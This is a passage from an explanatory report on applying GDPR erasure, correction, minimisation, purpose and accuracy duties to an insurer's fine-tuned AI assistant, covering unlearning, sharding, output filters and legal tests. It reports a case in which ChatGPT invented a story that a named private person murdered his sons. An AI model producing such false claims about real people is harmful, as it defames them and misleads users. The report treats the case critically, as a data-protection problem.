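No EU law specifies an acceptable epsilon. The EDPB recommends that authorities check whether developers used techniques such as differential privacy, but gives no value for epsilon. Szep and colleagues used values from 2 to 8 for each training example. At a 1% false positive rate, ε = 2 limits the detection rate to 7.4%, while ε = 8 gives no useful limit. Differential privacy still reduced one of their measures of leaked names by more than 60% on the discharge summaries, although training was unstable. Because differential privacy can reduce leakage even when its guarantee is weak, the insurer should report the guarantee and the test results separately.

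Delta needs the same scrutiny. Szep and colleagues set it at 0.00001, but Cohen and Nissim's limit on the probability of singling someone out includes delta multiplied by the number of records. For 200,000 conversations that product is 2, and since no probability can exceed 1, the limit would rule nothing out. The insurer would need a much smaller delta to rely on Cohen and Nissim's result.

Choosing epsilon, like setting ten days for deciding on an erasure request, is a legal interpretation as well as an engineering decision. The catalogue should record epsilon, delta and the protected unit, because "trained with differential privacy" alone is too vague for a reviewer to check. It should also record who approved these choices and why.

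The record should also state which training data the guarantee covers. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) presents a language model trained with differential privacy, but the insurer can't assume that the model it obtained was trained this way. If the customer had also described the burst pipe on a public forum, and the developer had used that post in the original training, the noise the insurer added during fine-tuning would not protect that post.

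## Access, correction and erasure after training

Suppose the insurer's engineers test the assistant and find that it can continue one of the customer's four conversations about the burst pipe almost word for word. Its weights then contain personal data, so the erasure request of 3 March applies to them as well as to the insurer's files. Deleting the files is ordinary database work. For the weights, the insurer can retrain all or part of the model, adjust it or filter its answers. These methods differ greatly in cost and in what they guarantee.

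### One erasure request in six places

| Place | Requirement that still works | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Source records | Delete everything under the customer's number except the payment record and the legal file | Backups that the system cannot edit |
| Training copies | Delete the four conversations from the training set and from every copy of it | Models the insurer has already trained |
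| Logs | Delete the customer's prompts and answers | Messages in which other customers mention this person |
| Retrieval store | Delete the claims notes and their entries in the search index | Answers the assistant has already given from them |
| Weights | None | There is no record to delete |
| Outputs | Delete stored answers and inferences | The assistant may produce the same statement again |

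Backups make erasure difficult even without AI. In 2025, 32 European data protection authorities examined how organisations handle erasure, and 764 answered their questionnaire. According to the EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), half of the responding authorities had concerns about backups. Many organisations had no procedure for applying erasure requests to backups and relied on automatic deletion or general retention periods. The EDPB accepts that editing a backup is not always advisable, since a company may need an intact copy after a ransomware attack. A company that leaves a backup unedited should keep track of erasure requests and apply them to any system it restores.

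The same rule should cover saved copies of the weights. If a new version of the assistant failed and an engineer restored last month's version, the customer's conversation would come back with it.

The authorities also found organisations that used weak anonymisation instead of deletion. If the insurer kept the four conversations for training and only replaced the customer's name with random letters, a passage about a pipe that burst during a sister's wedding could still identify the customer.

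When personal data appears in an answer, the engineers have to find out where it came from. The French authority CNIL warns in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) that people may blame a model for data that came from a connected knowledge base, so the engineers should ask the same question with the retrieval store switched on and then off. If the assistant reveals the customer's settlement only when the store is on, deleting the claims note fixes the problem the same day. If it still reveals the settlement with the store off, the engineers have to deal with the model's weights.

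### Access and correction

A request for access needs separate answers for the training set and the model. The insurer can find the four conversations by customer number and test whether the model has memorised them. If the test finds a match, the CNIL expects the insurer to confirm this and supply examples of the output. If the test finds no match but the insurer can't rule out memorisation, the CNIL recommends telling the customer that the model may have memorised some of their data.

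Correcting the claims file and the retrieval store affects the assistant's next answer, but correcting the training set doesn't change the model's weights. *Effective implementation of data subjects' rights* (Shrishak, 2025), a report commissioned by the EDPB, treats correction of a trained model as erasure followed by the addition of new data, so correction raises the same difficulties as erasure.

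An AI system can make false claims about a person even when there is no wrong record to correct. In March 2025, noyb (2025) complained to Norway's data protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen who had asked ChatGPT who he was. ChatGPT invented a story that he had murdered two of his sons, and included his real home town and number of children. noyb argued that this breached the GDPR's accuracy principle. It asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model to produce accurate results about him. It also suggested a fine.

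According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, OpenAI replied that the complaint concerned a version of ChatGPT it had since improved with online search. noyb agrees that the false story stopped after the update. But a search result can change an answer without correcting the model's weights, so outsiders can't tell whether the model would still generate the false story without search.

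Such a correction is hard to test. The Decoder tried five chatbots and could not reproduce the story, and it noted that nobody could rule out the influence of earlier prompts without the full chat history. noyb says ChatGPT's memory function was off. A useful test has to record the exact prompt, the model version and the settings, and repeat the question many times, because a single correct answer is almost no evidence that the problem has gone. If the false statement appeared in 1% of answers, the chance of seeing none in 300 independent attempts would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

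### Removing data and suppressing outputs

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) argues that people confuse removal with suppression, though neither guarantees the other. Removal means that particular training data no longer influences the weights, while suppression means that the system is less likely to produce certain outputs.

A suppressed conversation may still be in the weights, where someone with a copy of the model could extract it. Removal can also fail to prevent an output, because models generalise. Even if a developer removes every example containing a phone number, the model might still generate that number from patterns in other examples. Bogen and colleagues also describe a user who gives a model facts about a person whose data the developer has removed. The model combines those facts with what it learned from data about similar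 people and reveals something sensitive about the person's health.

Whether removal or suppression is the right goal depends on what went wrong. If a company had no lawful basis for training on someone's messages, filtering the model's output does not undo that use. If a chatbot falsely says someone committed a crime, suppression matters more, and there may be no training record to remove. The insurer's customer needs both, because the insurer no longer needs the conversations for training and the assistant can reveal one of them.

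Bogen and colleagues cite a 2019 judgment on Google as a precedent for suppression. The EU's Court of Justice required Google to remove certain links from its European search results, but not necessarily to delete the underlying data. The comparison helps the insurer less than it seems to, because the insurer controls both the assistant's answers and the weights behind them. Google does not control a newspaper's article in the same way, and the newspaper may have its own legal reason to keep it after Google removes the link.

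### Full retraining

The most reliable way to remove the conversations is to delete them from the training set and train again. This is often too expensive for the largest models, but the insurer only has to repeat its own fine-tuning. Its engineers must start from the developer's original weights, because the deleted conversations would still influence a model retrained from the current assistant's weights.

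Retraining guarantees that the deleted conversations had no part in the new fine-tuning, but it does not remove what other customers wrote about the person or anything the developer's model learned from a public post.

The acceptance test should check the training process, because nobody can confirm the removal by inspecting the new weights. Training is partly random, so two runs on the same data can produce different weights, and Shrishak cites research in which training sets with no examples in common could produce similar weights. The test passes only if the customer's number is absent from the list of conversations in the run, the run started from the developer's file, and the live assistant uses the new weights.

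The CNIL allows companies to retrain periodically and handle several requests together. It ties the schedule to the GDPR's response period of one month, or three with an extension. The insurer keeps a customer's conversations out of new runs from the day a request arrives, so the longest wait is:

longest wait = time between data cut-offs + time from cut-off to release

If a company retrains its model every three months and needs a week for training and testing, a customer could wait three months and a week, which is too long even with the extension. Retraining every two months would meet the extended deadline.

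### Training in separate shards

Sharding reduces the amount of retraining needed after an erasure request. The best-known version is SISA, short for Sharded, Isolated, Sliced and Aggregated. The insurer would divide its 50,000 customers into 20 groups of 2,500, called shards, and fine-tune a separate model on each. For every answer, the system would run all 20 models and combine their predictions, for example by averaging their probabilities for each possible next token. When a customer requested erasure, engineers would retrain only the model whose shard contained that customer, or 5% of the system.

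The saving shrinks as requests accumulate. If requests fall on shards at random, each one misses a given shard with probability 0.95. For *r* requests, the expected number of shards to retrain is:

20 × (1 − 0.95ʳ)

| Requests handled together | Shards to retrain, on average | Share of the system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 23% |
| 10 | 8.0 | 40% |
| 30 | 15.7 | 79% |
| 60 | 19.1 | 95% |

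If the insurer handled each month's 30 requests together, it would retrain about 16 of the 20 shards. This would save only about a fifth of the computation needed to retrain everything once a month. Handling each request separately would take 30 × 5%, or 150%, of the computation for a full run.

Each customer's conversations must be in the same shard. If the insurer assigned conversations to shards at random, a customer with four would affect 3.7 shards on average, and one request from that customer would mean retraining 19% of the system.

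With more shards, each request would require less retraining. With 100 shards, 30 requests would affect about 26% of the system. But each model would learn from only 500 customers, which would probably make it less accurate, and the system would have to run 100 models for every answer. Shrishak suggests putting the data that people are most likely to want deleted into the same shard. The insurer could group customers who have cancelled their policies, if they make most of the requests.

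SISA can also split each shard into slices and add them to training one at a time, saving the weights at each stage. Engineers can then restart from the last version trained without the customer's data. They must delete every later version, since the customer's data influenced it.

For the data in the shards, this method gives the same guarantee as full retraining. All 20 models are built on the developer's original weights, so anything those weights contain about the customer remains. The insurer trained its existing assistant on all the conversations together, so it would have to rebuild the assistant once to use this method. The acceptance test checks that the customer's number appeared in only one shard, and that retraining changed that shard's weights and left the other 19 files identical.

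### Approximate unlearning

Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights instead of training new ones. A common method, gradient ascent, reverses the training update for the data that the model should forget:

new weights = old weights + learning rate × gradient of the loss

One way to try to erase a customer's conversation from a trained model is to train the model further so that it gets worse at predicting that conversation. Developers often add ordinary training on other data to preserve the model's general ability. Some other methods train the model to answer "I don't know". Others, such as RMU, change the values the model computes internally before answering.

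These methods take far less computation than retraining, but their guarantees are weak. Some come with a mathematical proof that the adjusted model is similar to a retrained one. According to Bogen and colleagues, nearly all of those methods are for classification models rather than models that generate text, and most unlearning methods for generative AI only suppress outputs. Developers of language models therefore depend on experiments to check whether unlearning worked.

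#### Whether removed data comes back

*PrivUn* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 methods for removing personal details, such as email addresses, from a trained model. The researchers fine-tuned the model LLaMA-3.2-3B on news articles and on emails from Enron, a collapsed American energy company, then applied each method using a fifth of the examples. For comparison, they fine-tuned another model on the news articles alone. They asked each model for the details directly, then with examples in the prompt, and finally after fine-tuning it again on 50 examples.

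| Model | Details recovered by asking | With examples in the prompt | After fine-tuning again | Score on news questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 14.5% | 29.9% | 60.6% | 27 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.5% | 0.5% | 54.3% | 27 |
| "I don't know" training | 16.7% | 32.6% | 67.7% | 29 |
| RMU | 0% | 0% | 18.3% | 8 |
| Fine-tuned on news alone | 0.02% | 5.0% | 13.1% | 27 |

After gradient ascent, the model would pass a test made up only of questions, but a little more fine-tuning brought back over half of the details. The fair baseline is the 13.1% recovered from the model fine-tuned on news alone, rather than zero, because some details may be easy to guess. RMU came closest to that baseline but badly damaged the model's answers about the news. Training the model to say "I don't know" slightly increased leakage.

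Chen and colleagues found that most methods mainly changed the model's last layers, the final stages of its calculation, and left much of the information in earlier ones. Unlearning also affected details the researchers had not targeted. After gradient ascent, further fine-tuning recovered 54.3% of the targeted details and 54.7% of the untargeted ones. Records of who had emailed whom did not predict which details the model would forget together. After unlearning one customer's data, the insurer would therefore need to test the model on other customers' data too.

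Other recent experiments also found that removed knowledge can return. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) used Llama-3.1-8B and WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge about biology and cybersecurity. After further training, models treated with RMU, an unlearning method, regained 27 percentage points of accuracy on the removed material, and those treated with a variant regained 30. Some models regained little, but only because unlearning had ruined their general performance, so recovery rates need to be read alongside general performance.

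Newer methods work better but do not solve the problem. *BLADE* (2026) achieved a combined score of 0.97, where 1 is best, on part of TOFU, a benchmark about fictional authors, but its performance fell after one round of fine-tuning on the removed data. The method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), applied to Llama 2, resisted such fine-tuning better than three common methods, but not as well as full retraining.

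*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) measures recovery on questions held back from the fine-tuning, which addresses the objection that anyone who fine-tunes a model on the removed data already has that data. Its method lowered recovery but did not eliminate it. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) also tested harmless fine-tuning on data that did not contain the removed knowledge. An extra training stage reduced the accidental recovery that followed, but made the model slightly less useful overall. A routine update could therefore bring back a customer's data without any attacker, so the insurer would have to repeat its tests after every update.

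#### A common test that can mislead

Developers often check unlearning with a membership inference attack, which is used to infer whether a record was in the training set. If the attack does no better than chance, they count the deletion as successful. Shrishak objects that a well-built model may resist such attacks even before unlearning. In Chen and colleagues' results, for example, one attack scored 0.436 before unlearning and 0.424 afterwards, where 0.5 is chance. A developer who relied on it could have declared the data deleted before attempting to remove it.

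### Output filters

A filter checks each answer before anyone sees it and leaves the model's weights unchanged. It is cheap and quick to install. The CNIL prefers general rules, such as software that detects names and replaces them with codes, over a list of people who have asked for erasure. The insurer would have to store that list securely, and unusual gaps in the assistant's answers could reveal who is on it.

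The insurer's assistant needs to address customers and name their repairers, so a rule against all names would not work. A better requirement is that the system shall block any name, address or phone number in its answer unless it also appears in the prompt. A detail missing from the prompt probably came from the weights or was a guess. This rule would still miss the sentence about the sister's wedding, which contains no name, address or phone number.

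Engineers should test the filter by repeating the prompts that revealed the conversation, then trying misspellings, other languages and requests to spell the answer backwards. They should also count how many harmless answers the filter blocks. The CNIL accepts filters only if the company shows that they are effective and that nobody can circumvent them. That condition may be impossible to meet literally, since Bogen and colleagues consider all suppression methods imperfect. The insurer can at least record which attacks it tried and how often each succeeded.

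### Formal definitions of deletion

Computer scientists have tried to define deletion precisely enough to prove that a system achieves it. Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020), in *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, compare two worlds. In one, the customer gives data to the insurer and later has it deleted. In the other, the customer never contacts the insurer. Deletion succeeds if the insurer's internal state and everything other people have seen are nearly indistinguishable between the two worlds:

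(insurer's state, others' view) after deletion ≈ (insurer's state, others' view) without the customer

This is stricter than the GDPR in several ways. The insurer would fail if it kept the payment record that tax law requires, or a log showing that it had handled the request. It would also fail if the customer's data had noticeably changed an answer to someone else before the deletion, even if that use was lawful at the time.

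*Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten* (Cohen, Smith, Swanberg and Vasudevan, 2023) relaxes the last condition. Its definition lets a company use data freely before deletion, but afterwards the company's state must be explainable by its dealings with everyone else. If a neighbour had repeated the customer's story to the insurer, the insurer could keep the neighbour's message.

They also prove that a company can meet this definition by publishing a series of updated models, provided that differential privacy covers the whole series. Shrishak argues that some unlearning is still necessary even with differential privacy, because each person keeps a small influence on the model, and suggests replacing the model once enough people have asked for deletion.

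The legal duty concerns personal data rather than influence, so neither definition matches it. A model might fail a strict mathematical test because it retains a tiny statistical influence from the four conversations, yet hold nothing that anyone could connect to the customer. There might then be nothing left to erase under Article 17. A model retrained without the conversations could satisfy Cohen and colleagues' definition and still reveal the customer's address because a neighbour had mentioned it. A proof of deletion is useful evidence, but a lawyer still has to compare what it proves with what the law requires.

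### What regulators have accepted and ordered

The CNIL weighs the sensitivity of the data and the risk to the person against the cost and feasibility of the remedy. In one example from its guidance, someone whose claim was in the training set of an insurance model discovers that the model reveals details of the settlement. The company must in principle offer a solution. In another example, a public figure asks for erasure from a large language model that gives accurate information about public roles. The company may in principle refuse because retraining would be extremely expensive.

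The CNIL's position on retraining has become more flexible. Its *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2024) told companies to consider retraining whenever it was not disproportionate, and did not offer output filters as an alternative. The 2026 text still ranks retraining as the most effective method but accepts a robust filter when retraining is disproportionate, either temporarily or permanently. It also warns that if unlearning techniques improve, companies may have to grant requests they can refuse today. The CNIL plans to clarify how the GDPR applies to models that are not anonymous, according to Digital Watch's *French data protection authority sets out 2026 GDPR and AI guidance agenda*.

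EU authorities can order a company to erase an unlawfully trained model. *The Deployment of an AI System*, a chapter of Almada's training course, reports that no authority had done so when the chapter was written, and describes deletion as a probable last resort against repeated breaches. Bogen and colleagues think that deleting a whole model because of one person's request would probably stretch Article 17 too far.

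American regulators have gone further by requiring companies to delete models and algorithms, though in response to misconduct rather than individual requests. Under a 2021 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the photo app company Everalbum had to delete face recognition models it had developed with users' photos. The Commission had accused it of misleading users about face recognition and of keeping photos after people deactivated their accounts. A 2022 settlement required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms derived from data that its app had collected from children without their parents' permission.

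The insurer can afford to repeat its fine-tuning, so it would struggle to argue that retraining is disproportionate. A filter is still useful while the customer waits. If the next data cut-off is 1 April and release takes a week, the insurer can complete ERA-1.2 as follows:

| Date | Action on the weights | Acceptance test |
|---|---|---|
| By 16 March | Switch on the filter | The prompts that revealed the conversation, and variants of them, no longer do so |
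| By 3 April | Tell the customer what the insurer has erased, and that the weights will take until 8 April and why | The letter reports on the files and the model separately |
| 8 April | Release an assistant retrained from the developer's weights without the four conversations | The training list contains no conversation under the customer's number, and the original prompts no longer reveal the conversation with the filter switched off |
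| 9 April | Delete the old weights, including saved versions and the cloud company's copies | An attempt to restore the old assistant fails |

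## Applying minimisation, purpose limits, accuracy and explanation to training

The insurer can test whether it has removed the four conversations by checking its training list for the customer's number. Several other GDPR duties have no such test. Whether 200,000 conversations are more than the insurer needs depends on how well a model trained on fewer would perform, which nobody knows until someone trains one. Whether the insurer may use them for training at all depends on why it collected them, and often on a balance between its interests and its customers'. A prediction about a customer can be a reasonable estimate and still be false. An explanation that satisfies an engineer may mean nothing to an applicant the insurer refused.

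Legislators deliberately left many of these terms open, and machine learning makes them harder to apply. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes purpose limitation and minimisation as the principles most often in tension with AI practice. Developers assemble training sets for purposes that nobody specified when collecting the data, and the sets are larger than any single purpose requires. A catalogue can still include these duties, but its entries must record comparisons and judgements as well as test results.

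### Minimisation as a limit on lost performance

The minimisation principle in Article 5 requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for its purpose. A reviewer can check a sign-up form against this rule one field at a time. That doesn't work for a training set, because removing any one conversation barely changes the model, while removing all of them leaves nothing to train on. Researchers therefore often define the necessary data as the smallest amount that keeps the system's performance within a stated tolerance of its performance with all the data.

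Biega, Potash and colleagues (2020), in *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization*, ran an early experiment with this definition. They consider "improving user experience" too general to be a purpose under the GDPR, so they used a measurable one, the accuracy of film recommendations. They proposed two versions of the rule, in which *k* is the number of ratings the system uses per person and λ is the tolerance:

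- Global: find the smallest *k* for which the average of error(*k*) − error(all) is at most λ.
- Per user: find the smallest *k* for which error(*k*) − error(all) is at most λ for every person.

The experiment used ratings from about 2,500 users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site. The researchers gave two standard algorithms all the ratings from 70% of these users, but only a few ratings from each of the other 30%. The algorithms then predicted ratings that the researchers had held back from the second group. One algorithm, nearest neighbours, looks for people with similar tastes. The other, SVD, summarises each person's tastes in 30 numbers. The table shows the typical error in stars, for ratings between 0.5 and 5, when the researchers picked the few ratings at random.

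| Ratings used per person | Share withheld | Error, nearest neighbours | Error, SVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1.062 | 0.876 |
| 7 | 90% | 1.013 | 0.843 |
| 15 | 79% | 0.963 | 0.828 |
| Up to 100 | 6% | 0.915 | 0.820 or less |

Withholding 79% of a person's ratings raised the error by about 5% for nearest neighbours and 1% for SVD. The losses were small partly because 61% of ratings were 3, 3.5 or 4, so a guess near the middle was seldom far off. The algorithms also had everyone else's full history, so the experiment shows that a company can collect less from some people after collecting a great deal from others.

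More data did not always help. When SVD used only ratings of each person's favourite films, its error rose from 0.886 with one rating to 0.999 with 15, probably because the extra ratings made the data on that person's tastes more one-sided.

The averages also hid large losses for some people, so a system could meet the global rule and fail the per-user one. Six characteristics, such as how many films a person had rated, explained at most about 10% of the variation in these losses for nearest neighbours and 40% for SVD. A company therefore can't easily predict who will lose from minimisation and has to measure the losses.

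#### What remains after minimisation

In *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning*, Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues (2024) removed individual values from a table, so they could keep one customer's age and another's account balance. On records from a bank's telemarketing campaign, they needed only 18.75% of the values to keep the drop in accuracy within 2%, and 6.25% to keep it within 5%.

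They then repeated the process five times with different random settings, keeping a quarter of the values each time. No two runs shared more than 25.51% of their data. If that figure is a share of the values kept, it is about the overlap expected between two random selections. So there was no single set of necessary data, and the bank could not have told a particular customer that it needed their age and not their balance.

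A smaller dataset also did not reliably protect privacy. In a second test, on images of handwritten digits, an attacker who had the original images could match nearly all of them to their reduced versions, even when only about a fifth of the data remained. Starting with the most distinctive values when removing data reduced this risk by more than half for the same loss of accuracy. A minimisation entry should therefore have a separate privacy test.

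Ganesh and colleagues also needed the full dataset to find out which parts they could do without. *Learning to Limit Data Collection via Scaling Laws* (Shanmugam, Shabanian and colleagues, 2021) avoids much of this problem by starting with a small amount of data. Its method, FIDO, collects data in batches and trains the model after each one. It fits a curve to the results and stops when the curve predicts too little improvement from more data. Performance usually improves slowly at first, then steadily, then hardly at all. FIDO fits each phase separately because simpler curves overestimated the benefit of more data. One risk of stopping early is that methods that choose the most informative data next can end up collecting most of it from a small group of people.

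Later work has not produced a standard test. *SoK* (Staab, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, found no agreed way to measure performance or privacy, and notes that "necessary" is hard to apply when much more data makes a model slightly more accurate. *Only Whats Necessary* (2026), on detecting unusual events in video, weighs privacy leakage alongside performance. *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025) instead counts the input features a trained model uses and aims to reduce that number. Counting features suits a credit model with 40 fields better than a language model, whose inputs are tokens on any subject.

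### A learning curve for the insurer

Suppose the insurer fine-tunes trial versions of its assistant on random samples of its conversations and tests each version on the same questions. One customer in ten writes in a minority language. All the figures are invented.

| Conversations used | Correct answers, all customers | Majority language | Minority language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 81.0% | 85% | 45% |
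| 25,000 | 86.2% | 89% | 61% |
| 50,000 | 89.0% | 91% | 71% |
| 100,000 | 90.4% | 92% | 76% |
| 200,000 | 91.0% | 92% | 82% |

The amount of data needed depends on the tolerance. If the insurer accepts a loss of five percentage points, 25,000 conversations are enough. A two-point tolerance requires 50,000, a one-point tolerance 100,000, and a half-point tolerance all 200,000. The GDPR doesn't set a tolerance, so someone with legal responsibility should choose it before seeing the curve. Otherwise the team could pick whichever tolerance justifies the data it already wants to use.

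With 50,000 conversations, the average falls by only two points, but results for customers who write in the minority language fall by 11. If the two-point tolerance applies to each language group, none of the smaller random samples is enough. A sample selected by language might be enough. The insurer could keep the roughly 45,000 majority-language conversations from the 50,000 sample, which were enough for that group, and add all 20,000 in the minority language, for a total of about 65,000. This assumes that each group's results depend mainly on conversations in its own language, which another trial could check.

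That solution uses every conversation from the minority group and only a quarter of those from the majority, so the minority gets a better assistant but faces a greater privacy risk. Ganesh and colleagues expect this pattern because minimisation tends to remove data that resembles the majority.

A rule like FIDO's would give yet another result. Going from 100,000 to 200,000 conversations adds 0.6 points, or 0.06 for each extra 10,000. If the insurer had decided to stop once 10,000 more conversations added less than 0.1 points, it would stop at 100,000. The catalogue entry could read: "Before each release, the team shall train on increasing samples and use the smallest that meets the approved tolerance for each language group." The completed table is the evidence. The team must delete the trial models afterwards, because these models may also have memorised conversations.

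The insurer can also move personal details out of training. Staab and colleagues describe systems that add personal information to the prompt only when a question needs it. The insurer could keep the real date of a customer's claim in the retrieval store and use an invented date in the training set. The assistant needs to learn how to answer questions about claim dates, not the date of a particular claim.

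### Purpose limitation and models with many uses

Minimisation assumes that the purpose is already fixed. *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (2021) divides purpose limitation into two duties. A controller must specify its purpose when it collects the data, and must not later use the data in a way that is incompatible with that purpose. Article 6(4) lists five factors for judging compatibility, which apply unless the person has consented to the new use or a suitable law allows it. Here they are applied to two possible uses of the support conversations:

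| Factor | Fine-tuning the support assistant | Training a model to detect fraudulent claims |
|---|---|---|
| Link between the purposes | Close, since both serve to answer questions | Weaker, since customers wrote to get help |
| Context of collection | A customer writing to their own insurer | The same, but few would expect an investigation |
| Nature of the data | Some messages mention injuries | The same, and the result may suggest a crime |
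| Possible consequences | The assistant might reveal a message | A wrong score could delay or block a claim |
| Safeguards | Invented names and dates, limited access | The same, and a person reviews every alert |

The first use is probably compatible and the second is doubtful. But the law doesn't set weights or a threshold for the factors, so two lawyers could agree on every cell and still reach different conclusions. Once someone has made the decision, software can enforce it. For example, the system can refuse to export conversations to a training project unless it finds an approved assessment for that project's purpose. The acceptance test requests an export for fraud detection using the approval for the assistant, and passes if the system rejects the request.

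A documented purpose can also be too vague to limit anything. *Purpose limitation*, from the EU-funded research project PANELFIT, includes a checklist for controllers to confirm that they have clearly identified their purposes and documented them. A company could write "improving user experience" and tick both boxes.

The compatibility test is hard to apply to general-purpose models because the developer can't list all their later uses. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB still expects some detail at the development stage. This may include the type of model, its expected functions, whether the developer will sell it or use it internally, and whether it is for research or commercial purposes. A regulator would learn much more from "a language model for customer support, for our own use" than from "AI development".

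*Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, 2024) proposes extending purpose limitation to the models themselves. In the paper's example, psychiatric patients let a university hospital use recordings of their voices for research. The hospital trains a model that predicts depression from speech, and both the data and the model are anonymous. An insurance company then obtains the model and runs it on calls from people applying for cover. The GDPR applies to those calls, but not to the transfer of an anonymous model. Applicants may also have little choice about consenting, because the insurer could deny them cover if they refuse.

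Under their proposal, companies could train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which the training data was collected. Anyone training on a dataset, even an anonymous one, would have to prove what those purposes were. Developers would also assess possible later uses and register the model with an authority if any were high-risk. The authority could then forbid them to publish the weights and require them to keep the model on their own computers and control who uses it.

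This would close a gap, because the reused model may harm people other than the patients whose data trained it. It suits a model trained on data with one clear origin, like the hospital's, better than a general language model. A language model's developer would struggle to establish why millions of people published the web pages in its training set, and could state a purpose so broad that it excluded very little. The proposal isn't law, but the insurer can apply part of it by contract. If it shares its model's weights with the university laboratory, the agreement can limit their use to a named research project.

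### Legitimate interest as a three-step test

Processing data for a compatible purpose still requires a legal basis. Asking 50,000 customers for consent would be slow, and many would not answer, so the insurer would probably rely on legitimate interest. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that AI providers often do so already, although this has been legally disputed.

Opinion 28/2024 sets out three conditions, all of which the insurer must meet and document:

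| Condition | What the catalogue can require | What a person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| The interest is legitimate | A dated statement of the interest, written before training | Whether it is lawful, clearly stated and real, not speculative |
| The processing is necessary | The learning curve, and a trial with names and dates replaced | Whether a less intrusive method would achieve the purpose |
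| People's interests and rights do not override it | Proof that each customer received a notice, and a working way to object | Whether customers would expect this use, how it could harm them, and which side outweighs the other |

The insurer can easily meet the first condition, because the EDPB gives a conversational agent that assists users as an example of a legitimate interest.

The second concerns the tolerance. The opinion refers to less intrusive alternatives that would achieve the purpose "just as effectively", which suggests a tolerance close to zero. But a footnote quotes an Advocate General, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, who thought it enough for an alternative "to be able to perform adequately". The insurer might justify using all 200,000 conversations under the first reading, but might have to stop at 25,000 under the second if 86% of answers correct is adequate. The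 tolerance is therefore a legal interpretation, and the insurer should record it as it records its reading of "without undue delay".

Nobody can calculate whether the third condition is met. The customer with the burst pipe expected a reply, but may not have expected the insurer to use the message to improve answers for everyone else. The EDPB considers that difference relevant and warns that mentioning training in a privacy policy does not by itself make people expect it.

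Safeguards can tip the balance only if they go beyond what the law already requires. Leaving out unnecessary conversations doesn't count, because minimisation is compulsory. The insurer's 30-day wait between informing customers and training could count, as could letting anyone opt out without giving a reason, or erasing data even when none of the grounds in Article 17 applies. A catalogue should mark these safeguards as conditions of the legal basis. Otherwise an engineer might remove the opt-out, thinking it optional, and the insurer could lose its legal basis for the whole training run.

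*Designing and Developing AI Technologies*, another chapter of Almada's training course, explains that legitimate interest can't justify using special categories of data, such as health data, because Article 9 has no equivalent exception. The insurer must therefore remove support messages like "I broke my wrist" from the training set or find an exception in Article 9 that covers them.

### Accurate about a person or accurate on average

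In law, personal data is accurate if it is true of the person it concerns. Engineers usually call a model accurate if its predictions are right often enough, or if its errors cancel out. Hoofnagle and colleagues describe advocates of big data who argued that a large enough dataset makes up for errors in individual records. The GDPR instead gives each person a right to have inaccurate data about them corrected.

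A model can be accurate on average but wrong about individual people. Suppose the insurer estimates how far its car insurance customers drive in a year. One drives 8,000 km and another 16,000 km, and the model estimates 12,000 km for both. The average is right, but each figure is wrong by 4,000 km. If the insurer stores 12,000 km as the first customer's mileage and sets the premium from it, that customer pays too much and can demand a correction under Article 16.

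Conversely, if the insurer trains the model only on city drivers, its estimates for rural drivers could be badly wrong even if every training record is true. Correcting records would not help. According to *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (2026), the GDPR's accuracy principle concerns correct records and the duty to rectify them, while the AI Act requires representative training data for high-risk systems. A requirements catalogue therefore needs separate entries for accurate records and representative data.

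Whether an inference is accurate also depends on how the insurer records it. Suppose its model gives each of 1,000 customers a 30% chance of cancelling, and 300 of them do cancel. If the insurer had recorded "this customer will cancel" for all of them, it would have been wrong about 700, even though the model's estimates were good. "On 1 March, the model estimated a 30% chance of cancellation" would be true of all 1,000. The system should therefore store an inference with its probability, date and model version, and keep it out of fields that staff read as facts. The insurer must still correct faulty inputs, such as a complaint that someone else had made, and run the model again.

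The assistant's answers need a stricter check, because customers will take a sentence such as "we paid your claim on 3 May" as fact. An assistant that answers 91% of test questions correctly can still give a customer the wrong date. The requirement could be that every date and amount in an answer about a claim must match the claims file. Testers could check this by changing the file and asking the same question again.

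### Automated decisions and the explanation they require

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the company must also let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

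Companies cannot always avoid Article 22 by having one firm calculate a score and another make the decision. In *SCHUFA* (2023), a bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant might not get an explanation from either company, because the bank would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would not have to explain it.

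Adding an employee who clicks "approve" may therefore change nothing for the insurer. The Court did not set a percentage, but if staff followed a risk score in 995 of 1,000 applications, the insurer would struggle to argue that they did not draw strongly on it. The catalogue can require the system to record how often staff depart from the score and why. The catalogue should also cover scores that the insurer sells or supplies to others.

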